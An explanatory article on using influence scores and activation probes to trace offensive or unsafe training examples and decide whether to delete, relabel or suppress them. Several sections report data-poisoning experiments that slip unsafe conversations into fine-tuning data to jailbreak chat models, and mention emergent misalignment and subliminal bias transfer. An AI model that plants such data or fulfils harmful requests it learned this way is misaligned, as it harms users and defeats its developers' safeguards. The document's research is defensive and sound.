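# Using influence scores to find offensive training examples, and deciding whether to correct or discard them

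## Influence scores and the choices a flagged text presents

An influence score estimates how much one training example contributed to something a machine-learning model does. Influence scores are a form of data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. Researchers have used them to explain predictions and find labelling mistakes. When a model writes insults or fails to detect them, influence scores can also help identify texts that may have contributed to this behaviour. The person who looks after the data (the curator) must then decide whether to delete, correct or keep those texts.

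In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, Han and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a detector to sort social media posts into offensive and harmless, using a popular commercial detector's verdicts as labels. On new posts, it caught 97.2% of the openly abusive ones but only 1.2% of the veiled ones, meaning posts that demean people without openly abusive words. The detector had learned to pass veiled posts from its training data, where about 2,000 of the 10,000 posts labelled "harmless" were veiled offences. Han and Tsvetkov traced one veiled post, whose writer claimed that a woman's chastity is the only thing that matters in choosing a wife, back to the training data. A training post near the top of one influence ranking for it was labelled "harmless", though its writer professes love for someone but prefers "the straight part" of them to the gay part.

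### How the score works

The calculation starts from the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to a particular answer. That answer is a label for a detector and a text, predicted word by word, for a language model. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of change in the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) that raises the loss fastest, and how steeply the loss rises. Training moves the parameters in small steps in the opposite direction.

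To trace a mistake, one computes the loss for the mistaken answer. Han and Tsvetkov paired the chastity post with the wrong label, "harmless". For a chatbot, the test item would be a prompt and the insult the chatbot wrote in response. The loss on such an item is low exactly when the model makes the mistake, so a training example that lowers the loss has made the mistake more likely.

The direct way to measure that push is to delete the example, train the model again and compare. This costs one training run per example, which is why, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, explain in their survey, most people now settle for estimates. The best known estimate comes from Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, who took an old tool from robust statistics and made it usable for neural networks. They imagine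 giving a training example *z* slightly more weight, work out how the trained parameters would shift, and then work out how that shift would alter the loss on a test item *q*. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means "makes the mistake more likely", the result is

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the training gradient, which describes how this one example pushes the parameters. It is small if the model already fits the example well. The first factor, ∇L(q), is the test gradient, which records the parameter changes that matter for the mistake. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, *H*, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe the inverse as measuring the resistance of the other training examples. This resistance is stronger where the loss curves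 steeply, so the same training gradient moves the parameters less in those directions than in flat ones.

Deleting an example from a set of *n* amounts to lowering its weight by 1/*n*, so the formula predicts that deletion will raise the loss on the mistaken answer by about score/*n*. (Koh and Liang's own quantity has the opposite sign, because they track how extra weight raises the loss. Anyone comparing papers has to watch for this.)

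The Hessian takes the most computation. It has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, and large language models have billions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing the matrix out. For language models, researchers now use EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature with small blocks, using one pair of matrices per layer; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the derivation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss has a single bowl shape, and neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss in a small image network that had not finished training, though researchers doubt that such accuracy would hold for large models.

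One can also drop the Hessian altogether. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with a single training step. A step on example *z* moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size. To a first approximation this lowers the loss on *q* by η times the product of the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, learning *z* makes the mistake more likely. Their method, TracIn, adds these products up over the course of training. Replaying every step would be impractical, so the usable version works from *k* saved copies of the model, or checkpoints:

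$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L_i(z)\cdot\nabla L_i(q)$$

Many people reduce computation further by using only the last checkpoint, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes. This can make the scores less accurate, because gradients shrink late in training. On a handwritten-digit task, Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the fuller calculation more closely than the final one did.

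Dropping the Hessian can change which text ranks first. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a test gradient of (1, 2). Training example A has gradient (3, 1) and example B has (0, 3). Their dot products with the test gradient are 5 for A and 6 for B, so B ranks first. If the training loss has curvature 1 along the first parameter and 4 along the second, dividing each term by its curvature gives 3.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so A ranks first.

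The two methods also measure different things. An influence function approximates what would happen if one example were missing, whereas TracIn divides the change in loss over the course of training among the training examples. Suppose a racist joke occurs a dozen times in a forum scrape. Deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so an influence function can give every copy a low score, even though together they harmed the model. Pruthi and colleagues consider this a weakness of influence functions. For a curator, the low score is at least accurate about deleting a single copy, but it doesn't imply that deleting all twelve would be pointless too.

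### The spam experiment

The idea of using these scores to repair a dataset goes back to an email experiment in Koh and Liang's paper. They took 4,147 training emails labeled "spam" or "not spam" and flipped a random 10% of the labels. They then simulated a person who checks emails one by one and restores any flipped label. The simulated person checked the emails in order of self-influence (the influence of an email on the model's loss for that same email), in order of training loss from highest to lowest, or at random. Over 40 repeats, checking by self-influence repaired the data fastest.

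This should work because when an email's label conflicts with those of similar emails, the model fits it only because that email is in the training set. Removing the email makes the loss on it rise sharply. Pruthi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on images, again with 10% wrong labels. TracIn recovered more than 80% of the errors in the first fifth of its ranking, while the two rival methods, including influence functions, recovered less than half.

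These results are encouraging, but the errors were planted, at random in the case of spam. Wrong labels on offensive text are not random, because annotators and detectors tend to miss the same sorts of insult. In Han and Tsvetkov's data, each mislabelled veiled offence was one of some 2,000, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to stand out by self-influence. This is a good reason to score training posts against known misses instead, and in practice against many misses at once, combining the scores into one ranking.

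### How people measure offensiveness

Choosing those test items and checking whether a repair worked both require a way to measure offensiveness, and every measure in common use makes errors.

Human judgement is the usual reference point. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three researchers, each with at least three years' experience of studying online toxicity, labelled Reddit posts about AI. On posts from the more heated forums, their agreement before discussion was 0.69 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent agreement, but the experts still differed on plenty of posts. The paper also tested eight language models as judges. The best one found 79% of the posts that people had called toxic, but 27% of the posts it flagged were not toxic by the human labels. Another model found 98%, but half of the posts it flagged were not toxic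 by those labels.

For ten years, Perspective API, the commercial detector that Han and Tsvetkov's model imitated, has been the standard automatic measure of toxicity. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built it, defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion, and the detector scores text for it from 0 to 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the detector. They report that it overrates the toxicity of reclaimed slurs, African-American English and replies that argue against hate, and misses hate that takes background knowledge to recognize. It gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026.

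The best-known test of what language models write also relies on Perspective. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. A model continues each opening, usually 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations, with 0.5 as the threshold for "toxic". When the researchers judged samples themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of human-written texts but only 80% of texts by the language model GPT-2, even though the test is meant to measure model-written text. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues recount that rescoring the same openings with a later version reduced the number rated toxic by a net 49%.

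The main open alternative is Detoxify, from Unitary. Its model card, Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, warns that comments with swearing or insults will probably be classed as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify's makers give the example "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", which scores 99.7%. Detoxify hardly discriminates between texts at the top of the scale. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) prints quite different texts that score within 0.003 of each other, including a description of a woman shouting profanities. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.91 between Detoxify and Perspective on one model's outputs. That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released and could easily share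 Perspective's mistakes.

Hartmann and colleagues' most serious complaint is that using one classifier both to filter the training data and to grade the model hides the classifier's errors. Influence scores have the same problem when a curator uses Detoxify both to choose the test items and to judge the retrained model, because the model will be fitted to Detoxify's scores, including its errors.

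### Removing, correcting, suppressing, keeping

Removal means deleting a flagged example before training the model again. Some papers call it filtering or discarding.

Correction means keeping the example and changing what it teaches, and how to do that depends on the data. For a detector, the curator keeps the text of the post and changes its label from "harmless" to "offensive". Language model training data has no such label, so someone has to rewrite the document or, if the example is an instruction with an answer, replace the answer. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) includes a rewriting task of this sort, in which a model must clean up a toxic sentence while keeping its meaning as close as possible to the original. This is easy for an angry complaint that contains a swear word, but much harder for a sentence that does nothing but insult. The third kind of data is the preference pair,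 a prompt with one accepted and one rejected answer, from which a model learns which kind of answer to favour. If the accepted answer is the offensive one, the curator swaps them, though a swap achieves little if both are offensive.

Koh and Liang's mathematics covers correction as well as deletion. Replacing example *z* with a corrected version *z′* raises the loss on the mistaken answer by about

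$$\frac{\text{score}(z,q)-\text{score}(z',q)}{n}$$

Deleting a mislabelled example removes its influence on the model, while correcting the label also adds a new influence, normally in the opposite direction. The estimated difference can be large. Suppose a logistic regression detector, the kind of model Koh and Liang used for spam, gives a post mislabelled as harmless a 0.9 probability of being harmless. The size of the gradient is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the label, which is 0.1 under the old label and 0.9, in the opposite direction, under the new one. Relabelling changes the gradient by the sum of the two, so its estimated effect is ten times that of deleting. This estimate relies on an approximation designed for tiny changes, so it is a reason to run the experiment but can't replace it.

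Suppression keeps the text in training but changes the loss to penalize the model for predicting the offensive parts. Those parts still serve as context for the words around them. The idea is that a model can learn what an insult is without learning to produce one. Keeping the example unchanged means that any limit on its effect has to come from elsewhere, such as other training data or later tuning.

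### Being offensive and causing offence

A toxicity classifier estimates whether a text is offensive, while an influence score estimates whether the text made the model produce or overlook offensive language. A text can have either property without the other.

Han and Tsvetkov's training set contained 2,000 openly abusive posts that were correctly labelled. These posts are as offensive as anything in the data, but the detector learned to recognise abuse from them, so deleting them for being offensive would make the detector worse.

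The reverse case is harder to spot. One of the cruder methods Han and Tsvetkov tried, which compares the model's internal representations of two posts, linked the chastity post to a question about whether misandry can count as sexual harassment. The question is not offensive. The detector may have learned from it that posts about relations between the sexes are harmless, or the method may only have matched the topic, and we can't tell which from the question's rank. Either way, relabelling the question as offensive would add an error to the data. Barez and colleagues' survey describes a stranger example, subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's hidden bias even when the output is only sequences of numbers. If a bias against some group were passed on this way, no toxicity classifier would flag the numbers, and a curator who traced the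 bias to them would find no insult to relabel or rewrite.

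## How scores for single test items are combined into one ranking

If a curator scores every training text against every offensive test item, the scores form a table with one row per text and one column per test item. To rank the texts for review, the curator has to reduce each row to a single number. Several methods do this, and they can put quite different texts at the top of the ranking.

Suppose there are four training texts and three test items. Text A is a joke about one small ethnic group. It contributes a lot to item 1, an insult against that group, and nothing to the other two. Text B is a rant that contributes something to all three. Texts C and D are harmless articles; C is long and D is short.

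| Training text | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Mean score | Mean rank | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (joke) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| B (rant) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3 |
| C (long, harmless) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 4 |
| D (short, harmless) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1 |

The order by mean score is C, A, B, D. The mean rank is the average of a text's places when the texts are ranked within each column, so a lower number means a more suspicious text. The order by mean rank is C, B, A, D, because A comes first in one column and last in the other two. The order by maximum, the highest score in each row, is A, C, B, D.

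The harmless article ranks above the rant under all three rules, but the joke ranks first, second or third depending on which rule the curator picks.

### What each rule rewards

When a training text's scores are averaged across test items, one very large score can outweigh all the others, and scores of opposite sign can cancel. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, call these effects dominance and compensation. For example, a text that scores +5 on one insult and −5 on another has a mean of 0, the same as a text about gardening that scores 0 on both.

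Averaging ranks limits how much any one test item can dominate the result, since a score of 9 counts no more than a score of 4.1 if each is the highest for its test item. Han and Tsvetkov ranked the training posts separately for each of 100 veiled offences that their detector had missed, then averaged the ranks. The number of test items made little difference. The top 2,000 posts in their best ranking contained 961 veiled offences with 100 test items and an average of 962 with 20. This is probably because every test item had the same wrong label, "harmless", so their gradients had much in common.

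Vitel and Chhabra propose positional voting, in which the top text in each column gets *k* points, the next gets *k*−1, and so on down to zero. In the table above, *k* = 1 gives C two points, A one and the others none, while *k* = 3 gives C eight, B five, A three and D two. The choice of *k* therefore determines whether the joke or the rant ranks higher.

To test the rules, Vitel and Chhabra planted wrong labels in eight language-understanding datasets, removed the 30% of examples that looked most harmful and retrained. Voting usually beat the mean when the scores came from TracIn or from DataInf, an approximation of influence functions that takes less computation. On the largest model they tried, voting did worse than the mean when the scores were cosine similarities. A plausible reason is that cosine similarity already evens out the sizes of the gradients, so voting then discards informative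 differences. However, they combined scores across the model's layers as well as across test items, so it's hard to know how much of the gain a curator would get from changing only how scores are combined across test items. The wrong labels were also planted on ordinary benchmark questions, and such errors may behave differently from insults.

The best evidence for using the maximum comes from research on selecting good training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to pick web documents that resemble benchmark questions. Models trained on documents that closely matched any single question averaged 62.2% on ten benchmarks, compared with 58.2% when documents were picked for their average closeness to all the questions and 56.0% with no selection. The method compared embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning), so this isn't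 a direct test of influence scores.

I would expect the maximum to do worse at picking texts for deletion, because of false alarms.

Suppose a harmless text has a one in 1,000 chance of an abnormally high score on any one test item. With 1,000 unrelated test items, the chance of at least one such score is 63%. Ranking texts by their highest score is therefore a reasonable way to choose which ones people should review, but it is risky to delete texts automatically on that basis.

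### Averaging the gradients first

The mean has one big practical advantage. An influence score is a product in which only the test gradient changes from column to column, so the rest factors out:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla L(q_k)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)=\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla L(q_k)\Big)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

The mean of the *K* separate scores on the left side equals the single score on the right, which is computed with the mean test gradient. A curator can therefore average the test gradients, multiply by the inverse Hessian once, and score each training text a single time without building the table. The same averaging works for TracIn at each checkpoint. Mean rank and maximum require every column of the table, which would mean ten trillion scores for 10,000 test items and a billion separately scored tokens (words or pieces of words).

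Many people replace the raw product of two gradients with cosine similarity, which divides that product by the lengths of both gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* gives the usual reason, which is that a few training examples have very large gradients and the raw product overstates their influence. In the table above, if C's gradient is four times as long as D's, cosine similarity gives the two equal scores. Dividing by the length of the test gradient doesn't change the relative scores within a column, but it gives every test item equal weight when one averages across columns.

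Normalising each pair in this way breaks the equality above. For example, if two test items have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), and two training texts have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), each text has a cosine of 1 with one test item and 0 with the other, so both average 0.5. Averaging the test gradients first gives (5, 0.5), which has a cosine of about 1.0 with the first text and 0.1 with the second. The second test item now has little effect on the ranking because its gradient is short. If it was the only item about a certain kind of insult, the training texts that contributed to that kind of insult will rank lower.

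An easy fix is to scale every test gradient to length 1 before averaging. The dot product of that average with a training gradient of length 1 equals the mean of the separate cosines. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) averages the separate cosines, whereas *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes one cosine with the gradient of the whole target set. Both papers report "cosine similarity", but their methods could rank the same data differently.

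### Subtracting a harmless set

None of this deals with text C, the harmless article at or near the top of every list. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *IF-GUIDE* with Pythia-160M, a small language model they had trained on a billion tokens of web text. They first tried the model's own output as test items, but it was too rarely toxic and too repetitive. They switched to continuations from RealToxicityPrompts that Detoxify rated as toxic, and scored the training texts with the mean test gradient. Starting with the highest scores, deleting up to a tenth of the training data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of it reduced toxicity by a third and made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

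The high-scoring documents often contained punctuation and common words such as "the". An insult is also a piece of English, and a long article helps a model to write English. To remove this shared part, Coalson and colleagues compute a second mean gradient from harmless continuations and subtract it:

$$\text{score}(z)=\big(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{harmless}}\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

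The subtraction happens once, before they score any training text, so it adds almost no computation. Suppose that on harmless test items the four texts from the table have mean scores of 0 for A, 0.3 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. Subtracting these from their original mean scores leaves A with 3, B with about 2.4, and C and D with 0, so the joke now ranks first, the rant second, and the two harmless texts last.

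A can easily lose its lead. If one subtracts the harmless means and then ranks the texts separately for each test item, B wins because it comes first for two of the three items. Adding seven more test items that resemble items 2 and 3 would also lower A's mean to 0.9, while B's would hardly change. A text whose harm is captured by only one test item will therefore drop in the ranking as the test set grows, and it drops faster with ranks than with scores. Using each text's maximum score would keep A first, but it would also favour texts that scored high once by chance. A safer approach is to collect several test items for each kind of offence and make a separate ranking for each kind. Somebody still has to read the joke, because the scores don't show whether A's 9 reflects a real contribution.

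If the toxic items mention Muslims or trans women more often than the harmless items do, the scores after subtraction will reflect the subject as well as the insult, and respectful texts about those groups can rise in the ranking. Including harmless items on the same subjects would reduce this risk.

Test sets for language models also have to be much larger than the twenty posts that were enough for Han and Tsvetkov's detector. Coalson and colleagues found that 1,000 items were too few, but that 10,000, half of them harmless, worked almost as well as their full set of about 84,000.

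### From tokens to documents

A single score for a whole document can miss one offensive sentence in a long page. A language model's loss on a document is the sum of its losses on the tokens, so the gradient is also a sum, and the document's score splits exactly into one score per token. Coalson and colleagues subtract the harmless set before computing these token scores.

Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens worked badly, because stray tokens in irrelevant documents can score highly. So they rank documents first:

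1. They set a threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores.
2. For each document, they count the tokens above the threshold and add up the scores of those tokens.
3. They rescale both numbers to run from 0 to 1 across all documents, and rank the documents by the harmonic mean of the two, 2*sf*/(*s*+*f*), where *s* is the rescaled count and *f* the rescaled sum.

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A document with one outlier token might have a count of 0.02 and a sum of 0.5, so its harmonic mean is 0.04. A document with 0.3 for both has a harmonic mean of 0.3 and ranks far above it. Since the documents are chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, the count works as a measure of density.

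They then go down the list and select each token above the threshold, plus one neighbour on either side, until they have 2% of all tokens. They need individual tokens because they later penalise the model for predicting them. A curator who wants to delete or rewrite documents could stop at the document ranking.

A percentile threshold is relative, so one token in a hundred lies above it even in a harmless corpus, such as a collection of recipes. The method finds the worst part of a corpus, but a person still has to judge whether that part is bad. Some odd documents also remain after all these steps, such as those that mostly repeat the same token.

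### Choosing better targets

Long outputs cause similar trouble on the test side. When a chatbot complies with a harmful request, most of its answer may be ordinary sentences. Pan and colleagues found that tokens with unsafe content have stronger gradients than ordinary tokens, but that the ordinary tokens are numerous enough to outweigh them.

They traced known unsafe training examples instead of the model's answers. To find these examples, they ran a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, over more than 40,000 training examples and got fewer than 200 candidates. People removed the false alarms, and the remaining examples became the target set. For short outputs, such as the name of an occupation, they kept the model's own answers as targets. They then deleted the training examples that ranked highest against the target set.

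The score now estimates which texts make the model more likely to produce outputs like the known bad examples, which may differ from what it actually says to users. If the classifier misses veiled insults, the target set will contain few of them, and the ranking may miss them too.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, keep the model's own answers but weight them. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad advice starts to behave harmfully in general. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, and another language model scored each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). The weight of an answer is its distance from the mean score for that question. With the sign chosen so that a positive influence score means more harm, the test gradient for one question is

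$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{10}(\bar s-s_i)\,\nabla L(r_i)$$

where *r*ᵢ is an answer, *s*ᵢ its score and *s̄* the mean of the ten scores. Answers that are worse than average count positively and better ones negatively. If five answers score 1 and five score 7, the weights are +3 and −3. Features that all ten answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel.

This is a neater version of subtracting a harmless set, because the harmless answers respond to the same question as the harmful ones. But if all ten answers to a question are equally harmful, every weight is zero and the question has no effect on the ranking. A curator would have to add answers from another source for the questions the model fails most consistently.

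### Comparing activations

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* produces its main ranking by comparing activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes a text, rather than by using gradients. The model was OLMo 2 7B, which, after training on preference pairs, became more likely to fulfil harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

Goodfire's researchers collected 150 requests of this kind that the model refused before the preference training and fulfilled after it. For each request, they ran both answers through the earlier version of the model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. They then averaged the 150 differences into a single vector, the probe. They computed a vector for each preference pair in the same way, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the accepted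 answer's, and scored the pair by the cosine similarity between its vector and the probe.

In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer is a poem mocking a public figure's looks and the rejected answer is a refusal. In the lowest-ranked pair, the accepted answer declines to write exaggerated insults and the rejected answer contains them. Pairs at the two ends of the ranking teach opposite behavior, so a curator deleting the highest-ranked pairs would want to keep the lowest-ranked ones.

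The score measures how closely a training pair resembles the bad behaviour, not what deleting the pair would do. A pair that the model already fits well has little effect on further training, but can still resemble the bad behaviour closely. The method also needs two answers to subtract. An ordinary web page has no rejected answer, so a curator would need some other baseline.

### Grouping columns and rows

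Averaging misses text A because it mixes unlike test items. One can instead keep the table and look for groups in it. Goodfire's researchers did this with random samples of user prompts and preference pairs. They used Ward's method, which starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups.

In the table of four texts, the columns for items 2 and 3 are almost the same, so they merge first and item 1 stays apart. Once the harmless means are subtracted, the joke ranks first for item 1 and the rant ranks first for items 2 and 3. The curator sees both and doesn't have to decide how many points of one harm equal a point of another.

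On the real data, some clusters were about formatting or wordier greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had learned to fulfil. One of these held preference pairs that taught compliance, and the other held pairs meant to prevent it by teaching refusal. Averaging over both would have hidden this difference. But the clusters mixed harmful requests that had format instructions with other harmful requests, and Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have identified the behaviour. Someone must also read the clusters and work out what they have in common.

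In the study of benchmark questions, averaging all the questions into one target gave 58.3%, grouping them into clusters gave 60.3% to 60.6%, and keeping them separate gave 62.2%.

One can also group the rows by the source of their texts. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* extends the usual formulas to a whole data source by adding up the scores of all its texts on all the test items. Its own method does not use the table. It takes a trained model, runs training in reverse on one source so that the model gets worse at predicting it, and measures how much the loss on a toxic test set rises. A large rise means that the source had made the model more likely to produce toxic text. The experiments used a model with 125 million parameters and eight sources, including Wikipedia and Hacker News.

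A sum grows with the number of texts, so a source can seem harmful just because it is big. For this reason the paper compares its estimates with models that all trained for the same number of steps, whichever source was left out. Scores for sources are useful for deciding whether to use a forum at all, but they are a poor guide to single posts, because a thousand vile posts can go unnoticed among a million decent ones.

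### What the scoring costs

Computing a gradient for every training text takes the most time. Scoring one billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, took Coalson and colleagues 145 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Using the smaller Pythia-160M instead, along with batching and lower-precision arithmetic, reduced this to 7.5 hours. Batching and lower precision made the work about 2.5 times faster, and the change of model accounts for the remaining factor of nearly eight.

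If computing time grows in proportion to the amount of text, a trillion tokens would take 7,500 H100 hours with the stand-in and 145,000 with the larger model. At Goodfire's assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that is about $19,000 or $360,000. The first sum is small for a company that trains large models, so it matters how small the stand-in can be. In Coalson and colleagues' experiments, the choice of stand-in made little difference, but their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues found that scores carry over only partly from one model to another and work best on the model that produced them.

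Approximations help, but speed alone is a bad reason to choose one. According to *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, DataInf is much faster than EK-FAC. Yet when Kachler and colleagues searched 10,000 chat examples for 66 toxic ones, DataInf took 84 minutes and did badly, while plain gradient similarity took 23 minutes and did far better. They also trained a small text encoder to imitate a gradient-based ranking. Training took about four minutes and the search about two, and the encoder did almost as well as the best gradient method, which took 80 minutes. But the encoder does much worse on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to find new or disguised insults.

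Activations take less compute than gradients. Ranking 378,000 preference pairs took Goodfire 12 H100-hours with the probe and 128 with a gradient method, while having a language model judge the pairs directly cost $500. The 12 hours don't include building the probe, for which Goodfire sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the format instruction, from both versions of the model. A language model then scored all 3.2 million answers. This sampling and scoring probably took more compute than the probe saved in ranking.

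## The case for removing flagged examples

Once a curator has a ranking, the simplest option is to delete the texts at the top and retrain the model. Nobody has to decide how to correct an offensive text, and the retrained model can't learn from a text that has been deleted. People who favour removal also argue that a few bad examples can do disproportionate harm, and that influence scores can find examples that ordinary toxicity classifiers miss.

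### How much damage a few examples do

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of harmful examples into a much larger set of harmless instructions and fine-tuned (further trained) three chat models on the mixture. Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 0.53% of the test prompts after training on the harmless instructions alone, and to 100% after training on the mixture. Llama 3's rate rose from 11.4% to 100%. If so few examples can do this, tracing and removing them looks like an easy repair.

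The damage is not always so dramatic. *DATE-LM* describes a similar test, with fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. A language model graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and only the worst grade counted as unsafe. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares of unsafe answers were:

| Source of unsafe examples and test prompts | Trained on harmless data only | Trained with unsafe examples added |
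|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 32.0% | 40.7% |
| XSTest-Response | 62.0% | 86.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 56.0% | 60.0% |

The middle column shows roughly the best that removal could achieve. A model trained without any of the planted examples would still give unsafe answers to 62% of the XSTest-Response prompts, probably because harmless conversations contain few refusals to learn from. On JailbreakBench, removing every planted example would improve the result by four points.

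A ranking also has to separate answers that help with offensive requests from answers that refuse them. In one planted example, a user asks how to make people believe that the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the answer sets out a disinformation campaign. In a different kind of training example, a user asks how to treat women as the Taliban do, and the answer is a refusal. Both prompts are vile, but only the first example teaches the model to help, and deleting the second would remove an example that teaches it to refuse.

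### Why not just use a classifier?

A classifier can find only the kinds of harm that its makers trained it to recognise. HarmFormer, the web-page classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), covers five: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. A web page that assumes nurses are women doesn't obviously fit any of them. To catch such pages, someone would have to define a new category, collect labelled examples and retrain the classifier.

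Pan and colleagues argue that attribution avoids this work. The curator needs only a few examples of the bad behaviour, perhaps from users' complaints or from reading a sample of the data, and can then rank the training set against them. Pan and colleagues also object that a classifier's output for a text doesn't depend on what the model learned from it.

This second argument works well for influence scores in general but less well for Pan and colleagues' own method. They use cosine similarity, so a post that barely changes the model can score as high as one that changes it a lot. They also used a classifier to find the target examples when the model's answers were long.

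Removal doesn't need influence scores either. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. On a test of harmful capabilities, this cut the model's margin over random guessing by a third, and the model kept its useful capabilities. This is good evidence that removal can work at the first stage of training. But weapons knowledge is specialised, and a model that has never read about a synthesis route will struggle to work it out. An insult needs only ordinary words and a target, so a model could plausibly put one together from the remaining data.

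### Finding 97 bad conversations among 41,797

Pan and colleagues' main experiment concerns jailbreaking, which means getting a model to fulfil requests it ought to refuse. They imagined an attacker who slips unsafe conversations into a company's fine-tuning data. The harmless part was 41,573 conversations from UltraChat, a heavily filtered collection. In one version they added 97 unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, along with 127 in which the answer handled an unsafe prompt safely. In the other they added 65 unsafe and 121 safe ones from XSTest-Response. (They put the share of unsafe examples below 0.025%, but these counts work out at 0.23% and 0.16%.)

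To make the gradients small enough to store, they compressed each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which means multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the angles between gradients, and so their cosine similarities.

They judged the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). At each point in the list, precision is the share of texts so far that are unsafe, and recall is the share of all unsafe texts found so far. AUPRC is in effect the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 0.2 here.

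On ToxicChat, DABUF, an attribution method, scored 52.0, and WildGuard, a classifier built on a language model with seven billion parameters, scored 44.5. On XSTest-Response, DABUF scored 74.1 and WildGuard scored 85.9. WildGuard and XSTest-Response come from the same team, which may have given the classifier an advantage. The results show that a general method with a small target set can come close to a specialised classifier, and sometimes beat it, on the kind of harm the classifier was built for, but they don't show that attribution is the better detector.

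The newest version of the paper, retitled *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses the problem that ordinary words outweigh the unsafe ones in a long text. The new method reduces the effect of the ordinary words in both the training texts and the targets, and works with a model's internal activations as well as with gradients. It substantially improves on earlier attribution methods and outperforms the best rival detectors, most of which are classifiers.

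### What changed after retraining

The case for removal also depends on whether deleting the flagged examples makes the model safer. Before any filtering, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to about 93% of the ToxicChat test prompts. Pan and colleagues deleted the 100 highest-ranked training examples and retrained the models. The retrained models gave fewer unsafe answers, and the improvement was larger than from filtering with the rival detectors. *DATE-LM* provides some further support. In its tests, deleting the top 30 examples by influence improved safety more than deleting the examples chosen by the comparison methods, at least when the training data contained no refusals.

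The size of the improvement is hard to estimate precisely because Pan and colleagues tested on only 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response. Changing one answer moves the result by 3.3 percentage points on ToxicChat and 5 on XSTest-Response. If a model gives unsafe answers to half the prompts, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 points with 30 prompts and ±22 with 20. Small differences between two filtering methods on these tests are therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

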